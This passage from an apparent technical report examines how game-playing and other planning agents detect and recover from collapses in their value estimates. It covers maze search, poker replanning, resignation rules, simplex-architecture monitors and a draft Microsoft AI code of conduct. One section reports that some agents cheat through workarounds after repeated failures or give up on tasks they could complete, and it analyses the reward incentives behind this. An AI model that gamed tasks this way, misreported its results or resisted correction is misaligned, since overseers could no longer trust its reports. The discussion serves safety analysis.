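Extra-Deep Planning did better than ordinary AlphaZero in every test maze. The difference was greatest when both gaps had moved to the opposite side, making the route from training completely wrong. Extra-Deep Planning solved that maze with a small planning budget, while ordinary AlphaZero did badly even with a fairly large one. A version of AlphaZero that explored without the policy head did better than the ordinary version in some mazes, but still much worse than Extra-Deep Planning.

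Tamassia and Böhmer then removed one change at a time in these two hardest tests. Restoring exploration by setting C to 1 hurt at small budgets but mattered less at large ones. Building a new tree at every step hurt more, though this effect also shrank with larger budgets. Without loop blocking, the agent scored close to zero at every budget. In one position it built a tree of 512 nodes and still planned towards the blocked corner.

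In these tests, keeping the tree was clearly better than starting again. The agent had built it with the correct map, so the tree contained corrections to the network's errors that the agent would otherwise have had to rediscover. Go programs are in a similar position, since a surprising move doesn't change the rules. Tamassia and Böhmer warn that keeping the tree could do harm if the environment kept changing during the test, because the tree would then contain results from an old map.

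The other two changes are less promising for Go. Loop blocking mattered most in the mazes, but Go's rules already forbid the repetitions it would remove. Greedy selection works in a maze because following a bad route far enough shows that it is blocked, but in a game a bad plan fails only if the opponent finds the right reply. A greedy search follows the reply with the best average for the opponent, so it may never return to a refutation that looked poor on its first visit. The tuned versions of ordinary AlphaZero also did best with greedy or nearly greedy selection (C at 0 or 0.1), so greedy selection can't explain most of Extra-Deep Planning's advantage.

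The mazes also had only 64 squares and involved no randomness, hidden information or opponent. Tamassia and Böhmer propose testing in larger environments next.

### Mixing old estimates with a new search

In *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied a similar problem, in which an agent has learned good estimates for one environment, but the environment changes and there is no time to retrain. One example is a system that positions ambulances around a city when unexpected congestion changes the travel times. The system has an up-to-date simulator but can't search for long.

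Their method, Policy-Augmented MCTS, runs an ordinary tree search in the updated simulator. It then combines the result with the old estimates and chooses the action a with the highest value of:

α · Q₀(s, a) + (1 − α) · G(s, a)

Q₀ is the old estimate of the action's value in situation s, G is the new search's estimate, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The old estimate is precise but may be wrong for the new environment, while the new one is right on average but noisy if the search was short.

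Suppose an agent takes a weighted average of its old value estimates and those from a short new search, with weight α on the old ones. If the old estimates are 0.80 for action A and 0.50 for action B, and the search gives 0.20 and 0.45, the agent plays A when α is above about 0.45 and B when it is below. The right weight depends on how much has changed and how noisy the search is. A large drop in the value estimate would be a reason to lower α, but a single drop doesn't show whether the old estimates are wrong everywhere or only in the part of the game that caused it.

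The method assumes that a small change in the environment leaves most good actions good. Pettet and colleagues prove a limit on how far the value of an action can move:

|Q₀ − Qₜ| ≤ γηR / (1 − γ)²

Qₜ is the action's true value in the new environment, γ is the discount, and R is the largest possible reward or penalty per step. To find η, one adds up how much the probability of each of an action's outcomes has changed, then takes the largest total for any action in any situation.

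This guarantee is very weak. In one of the paper's examples, an agent crossing a frozen lake at first always moves in the direction it chooses. The ice then becomes more slippery, so the agent moves as intended only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side or the other. This makes η equal to 4/3. With a discount of 0.95 and R set to 1, the limit is about 507, although no two values in such a problem can differ by more than 40. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

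In those experiments, the team changed conditions such as gravity in a pole-balancing task. With limited search time, the method did better than AlphaZero, ordinary tree search, and a network trained by deep Q-learning. An earlier version of the work, *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022), used the old estimates to guide the search while it ran. It earned more reward than the old policy alone under several changes, and needed far fewer search steps than unguided search. When the team later compared the two designs, combining the estimates after the search worked at least as well and was easier to analyse.

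Combining the two estimates helps only if they make different errors. The 2016 AlphaGo had two such estimates, one from its value network and one from its playouts. Later programs have only the network, so a new search would mostly repeat the old misjudgment, and no choice of α would remove it. To use this method after a collapse, a Go program would need another way to score positions, such as playouts or a second network with different training.

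### Tracking how uncertain the estimates are

An agent that measured how uncertain its old estimates were could rely less on the doubtful ones. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) adds a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance, to programs like AlphaZero and MuZero. AlphaZero has this uncertainty even though it is given the exact rules, because its value network has learned from a limited set of games.

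*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* attaches an uncertainty to each of the network's values and carries it up the tree along with the value. The difficult step is combining the uncertainties of many positions, because their errors may not cancel out. The values all come from the same network, which may make the same mistake in every position that contains a certain shape. If the typical error is 0.2 per position, the average of 10,000 positions could then be off by the full 0.2, whereas with independent errors it would be off by only about 0.002. The method therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined uncertainty.

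Tracking the uncertainty of its value estimates could help an agent with both the first and last steps of recovery. A high estimate with large uncertainty would be a warning before any drop. After a drop, the agent could search the moves it knew least about, or prefer moves with more reliable values. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take a related approach for agents in changing environments in *Act as You Learn*. Their planner updates its model as it acts and separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. It uses both to choose actions, and they report that it adapts faster than earlier methods and is no less safe.

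No one has shown that either method would have detected a blind spot like KataGo's. An uncertainty estimate learned from the same games could be just as overconfident there as the value head.

### Solving the rest of a poker hand again

The clearest measurements of how much replanning after a surprise helps come from poker. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet almost any amount. The game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, so Libratus first solved a simplified version with only a few bet sizes. This solution, called the blueprint, was a plan for the whole game, but it didn't include responses to bets of other sizes.

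Earlier programs rounded an unexpected bet to the nearest one in the plan. In an example from *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018), a program treats a bid of $150 as $200. The program then responds to the wrong amount, and an opponent who knows this can choose bets for which rounding works badly.

When an opponent made an unexpected bet, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again with that bet included (Brown and Sandholm, 2017, *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*). It added the new solution to its plan and repeated the process if the opponent made another unexpected bet.

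Researchers tested the benefit of solving again in a smaller form of poker. One player could bet half, three quarters or all of the pot, but the other player's plan didn't include the three-quarter bet. The researchers measured the second player's exploitability, which is how much a perfect opponent could gain per hand, in thousandths of the big blind (a forced bet at the start of the hand). Exploitability was 1,465 when the second player rounded the three-quarter bet to a size in its plan. Solving again after the bet reduced this to 119 with the best method and 150 with the worst.

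Replanning in poker is harder than in Go because the cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin game. The first player sees how a coin landed and can either sell it or play. Selling is worth $0.50 if the coin landed heads and −$0.50 if it landed tails. If the first player plays, the second player guesses how it landed and wins $1 for a correct guess or loses $1 for a wrong one.

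The second player's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. If the two selling prices were swapped, that would rise to 75%, even though the second player would face the same choice with the same payoffs. The second player therefore can't work out how often to guess heads from the current situation alone, because the answer depends on what the first player could have earned by doing something else.

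For this reason, Libratus couldn't discard its whole plan after an unexpected bet. It replaced the moves but kept the plan's estimates of what the opponent could have earned with other choices. It chose the new moves to try to ensure that the opponent gained nothing by making the bet.

Those estimates can be good even when the planned moves are poor. One test used a simplified game 0.02% of the size of the full one. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting strategy for one player by 112 units and the strategy for the other by 21. Yet solving the simplified game gave an estimate that the second player would win 35 units per hand under perfect play, close to the true figure of 37.

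An agent whose value estimate has collapsed is in the opposite situation, because the estimate itself was wrong. Brown and Sandholm prove that, for one of their methods, errors in the old estimates raise exploitability by at most twice the largest error. This bound is useful when the estimates are nearly right, but it guarantees little after a collapse.

Replanning can also do harm if the program keeps the wrong beliefs. The simplest method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far, and infers from this which cards the opponent probably holds. This worked surprisingly well in most tests, but in one it raised exploitability from 41 units under the old plan to 397.

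Brown and Sandholm reduced this danger by giving each old estimate a range of likely values instead of treating it as exact. In that same test, adding the ranges reduced exploitability from 30 to about 11. The ranges helped in all but one of their comparisons, which makes this some of the best evidence that an agent should account for its uncertainty when it replans.

Libratus played four top professionals over 20 days in January 2017 and won by 147 units per hand over 120,000 hands. Replanning was a key part of the program, but the match doesn't show how much of the win came from replanning and how much from the blueprint.

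The method requires exact knowledge of the rules and enough time to solve what remains of the hand. Libratus used it only from the third of the four betting rounds, when less of the hand was left. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* makes it practical earlier by limiting how far ahead the program looks, so the program can replan after every action by the opponent.

Go programs already search again after every move, so they would gain much less from this approach than the poker programs that rounded bets. They also can't compute an exact solution to the rest of the game during play. Their new search still depends on the value and policy heads. If the policy head gives a very low prior to the move that would save the game, the agent can detect the drop in value, search for longer and replan from the right position without ever searching that move adequately.

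## When to gamble, when to play safe and when to stop

An agent that detects a collapse and searches again may still have no good move. It can keep maximising its chance of success, switch to a more cautious policy, or stop and hand the problem to someone else. The sensible choice is disputed. Game programs have only one stopping rule, resignation.

### When to resign

AlphaGo resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%. A program that uses this threshold and has accurate estimates would still have won up to one in five of the games it resigns. Resigning saves time but can't improve the result in Go, because the worst that can happen to a player who continues is the same loss.

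Silver and colleagues based AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold on measurements. The program played 25,000 training games per round and resigned the clearly lost ones to save computation. In 10% of games it had to play to the end, so the researchers could measure how often a player won after its estimate had fallen low enough to resign. The training system then set the threshold automatically to keep wrongful resignations below 5%.

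In an invented example, the program plays 2,500 games to the end. With a resignation threshold of 10%, one player would have resigned in 2,000 of them, but came back to win 90 of those. That is 4.5% of the resignations, so the threshold is acceptable. With a threshold of 15%, there would have been 2,200 resignations and 176 comebacks, or 8%, which is too many.

This method works even if the estimates are badly calibrated. If the network is too pessimistic about losing positions, comebacks are more common and the threshold moves down. But the 5% limit is an average over self-play games, and positions after a collapse are a small and unusual part of them. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 resignations follow a collapse in some rare kind of position, and 15 of those 20 are wrong. If 75 of the other 1,980 are wrong, the overall rate is 4.5%, so the program meets its limit even though most of its resignations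 after that kind of collapse are wrong.

In self-play, a program also makes its comebacks against an opponent of equal strength. A human with one minute per move may make more mistakes, so a program that plays humans should probably resign later than its training games suggest.

The larger problem is that the rule depends on the value estimate, which has just proved unreliable. Before a collapse the estimate is too high, so the rule doesn't take effect even when the agent is already in trouble, as KataGo was with its rings. After a collapse the estimate may be too low, as AlphaZero's was after it searched the Penrose chess position, where resigning would have turned a draw into a loss.

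People who run matches between chess programs often end a game only after the score has stayed very low for several moves in a row. Waiting protects against a brief error in the search, and in a game it only takes extra time. It doesn't help if the network's estimates are wrong for every position in the sequence.

### Carry on, take care or hand over

The argument for carrying on is that a collapse changes the agent's estimate of its position but not its goal. If its real chance of winning was 25% all along, it should now play the moves it would have played with an accurate estimate. Some of these may be gambles, because taking risks can improve the chances of a player who is behind. In Go, this argument is hard to fault in principle. In practice, the agent plays the move its model rates highest, and after a collapse there is more reason than usual to suspect that this rating is another overestimate.

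The argument for caution is that the agent has learned its model is wrong about something and can't tell what else the model has wrong, so it should prefer actions with tolerable results even if the model is wrong again. In Go, caution has little value except as a way to win, because no outcome is worse than losing. SAI won more handicap games when it acted as if it were less far behind, but this was a better way to beat a weak opponent, not a way to limit the damage.

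The argument for stopping is that an agent judges its own reliability poorly. Another program or a person may have better information, or at least make different errors, and will have a smaller problem to fix if the agent stops early. But stopping gives up any remaining chance that the agent would succeed on its own, and it works only if another program or a person is available to take over.

### Losses without a limit

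However badly a Go program plays, it can lose only the game it is playing, but a delivery robot that is already late can still injure someone, and a trading agent that borrows money can lose more than it started with.

A hypothetical trading agent is trying to finish the day without a loss. Its price forecast has just proved badly wrong, and it is $10,000 down. It can increase its position, betting that the price will recover, or reduce it and accept a smaller chance of breaking even.

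| Action | Breaks even | Loses $12,000 | Loses $1 million | Average loss if capped at $12,000 | Average loss without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase the position | 30% | 69% | 1% | $8,400 | $18,280 |
| Reduce the position | 10% | 90% | 0% | $10,800 | $10,800 |

An agent that maximises its chance of success increases its position whether or not there is a cap on its losses. If someone else covered all losses above $12,000, increasing the position would also be the better choice on average. Without that cap, the 1% chance of losing a million dollars adds nearly $10,000 to the average loss, so the agent does better on average to reduce its position.

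Even if the agent should minimise its average loss in dollars, it needs to know the probabilities to decide whether to carry on. Increasing the position is better on average only if the chance of the million-dollar loss is below about one in 400. The agent has to estimate that chance with a model that has just been badly wrong, and its experience probably includes few losses of this size. It would need about 1,200 similar trades without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was low enough.

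A cautious agent doesn't need to know the exact chance of disaster. It could assume that the chance lies between 0 and 2%, then choose the action that loses less on average if the chance is 2%. Increasing the position would then lose $28,160 on average, so the agent reduces it. Brown and Sandholm's poker program similarly benefited from treating its old estimates as ranges.

The range can't include every outcome the agent could imagine, however, because an agent that guarded against all of them would never act. Reducing the position could also end in disaster, for example if the market closed before the agent could sell.

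Caution matters more if the agent will face the same choice many times. If it takes a 1% risk of ruin after each of 100 collapses, it has a 63% chance of being ruined at least once. This matters less for a Go program, which starts each game with an empty board, than for a trader who can't start again after going bankrupt.

### A simple controller in reserve

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the simplex architecture, a control engineering method for taking over from a complex system without relying on its own estimate of how well it is doing. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time because it performs better than a simpler one, although nobody can prove that it is always safe. Engineers also build a second controller that is simple enough to verify, and work out the states from which it can always keep the machine safe. A monitor checks at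 short intervals whether the complex controller's next command could take the machine outside those states. If so, the simple controller takes over.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The backup was less capable, but engineers had decades of experience with those laws.

For example, suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs 2 metres to stop from top speed. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before it starts to brake. The complex route planner can therefore control the robot as long as the nearest obstacle is more than 2.2 metres away. When an obstacle is closer, the simple controller brakes.

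This rule doesn't use the planner's estimate of its chance of completing the delivery. The robot brakes even if the planner estimates a 99% chance that the path is clear. But the monitor must measure the distance with a sensor that doesn't share the planner's errors. If both rely on the same camera and neural network, and the network fails to recognise a glass door, the robot will drive into it.

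The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the surroundings. A margin of 2.2 metres is enough for a wall, but a person walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second covers about 3 metres before the robot stops, so the margin has to be about 5.4 metres. The monitor must also act before the robot leaves the safe set, because the engineers' proof doesn't cover states outside it.

The robot also needs a safe state to retreat to, and standing still on a pavement is usually one. Go has no equivalent, because a player can't pause the game and resigning produces the loss that the program was trying to avoid.

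Benson's algorithm, published in 1976, can prove that a group of Go stones is safe, meaning that the opponent could never capture it even if its owner passed on every turn. The algorithm doesn't use a neural network, so KataGo's overestimates of the safety of its ring-shaped groups wouldn't affect it. But few groups meet this standard in the middle of a game, so a monitor based on the algorithm would raise an alarm on nearly every move, too often to be useful.

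### Failing a task openly

An AI agent that writes software or handles email rarely has a verified controller in reserve, so it usually has to stop and hand over to a person. Microsoft took this approach in the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct it published for its own models on 14 September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft centres on human control. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

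Other parts of the draft support that rule. *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the code takes priority over users' preferences and any particular task. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists staying within operators' limits, making reasoning visible and not hiding actions among the requirements. A model also must not resist when authorised people correct it or shut it down. Any agents it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions, so a model can't avoid a rule by passing the task on.

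A rule like this matters because some agents cheat after repeated failures. Cheating can hide the failure, so people may rely on a wrong result. If the agent admits failure instead, someone else can try the task.

Whether an agent learns to admit failure depends on how its training rewards it. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for a task that appears complete and nothing for admitting failure, and developers detect 10% of workarounds. The penalty for a detected workaround would have to exceed 9 points to make workarounds score worse on average than admitting failure. If admitting failure earned half a point, a penalty of just over 4 would be enough. But the agent would then also score better by giving up on any task it had less than a 50% chance of completing honestly.

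Developers could check whether an agent abandons tasks it could have completed by adapting the method Silver and colleagues used to check for wrongful resignations. They could make the agent continue with one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise abandon, then count how many it completes. They would have to do this in a simulation or on harmless tasks, so the results might not apply to tasks where continuing is dangerous.

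Microsoft's rule covers only part of what can go wrong in a collapse, because an agent can lose a great deal of money without breaking any rule. The trigger also depends on the model recognising that it can't finish the task within the rules, and that same model may be failing.

The power to shut the model down can provide an independent trigger. Сизов reports that the draft forbids models from escaping the control of authorised people or systems, so an automated monitor could presumably hold this power, as in the simplex architecture. A person reading the model's reasoning may be too slow, or may see no reason to intervene, because an agent with a blind spot can sound confident until it has caused harm.

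There is no evidence yet of how well Microsoft's models would follow the code. The company had not used the draft in training before publishing it. It planned to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use it to guide model development from 2027, Gibson reports.

### When stopping does harm

The main objection to stopping is that it can itself be dangerous. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in the five seconds that a distracted driver might need to take control. If the car instead brakes to a halt in its lane, the vehicle behind may hit it.

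Engineers of self-driving cars therefore plan for a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way of traffic. To get there, the car has to steer across the road and judge whether the next lane and the roadside are clear. For this it may need the same perception system that has just failed.

A fallback can make things worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the car had mistaken the crash for a side impact. Pulling over may be sensible after a side impact, but here the car should have stayed where it was.

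Stopping can be costly for a trading agent too. If it stops placing orders, it still owns what it has bought, and its losses can keep growing. Its safe state is to hold nothing, which it can reach only by selling, perhaps at a very bad price.

Designers should therefore decide where an agent can safely stop before they deploy it, rather than leave the agent to work this out during a collapse. A delivery robot can usually stand still and call for help. A car on a motorway needs a fallback with its own sensors and enough time to use them. If the car has no safe place to stop and nobody can take over, it has to keep driving cautiously. It can slow down gradually and leave larger gaps, which gives it more time to react whatever its model has got wrong.
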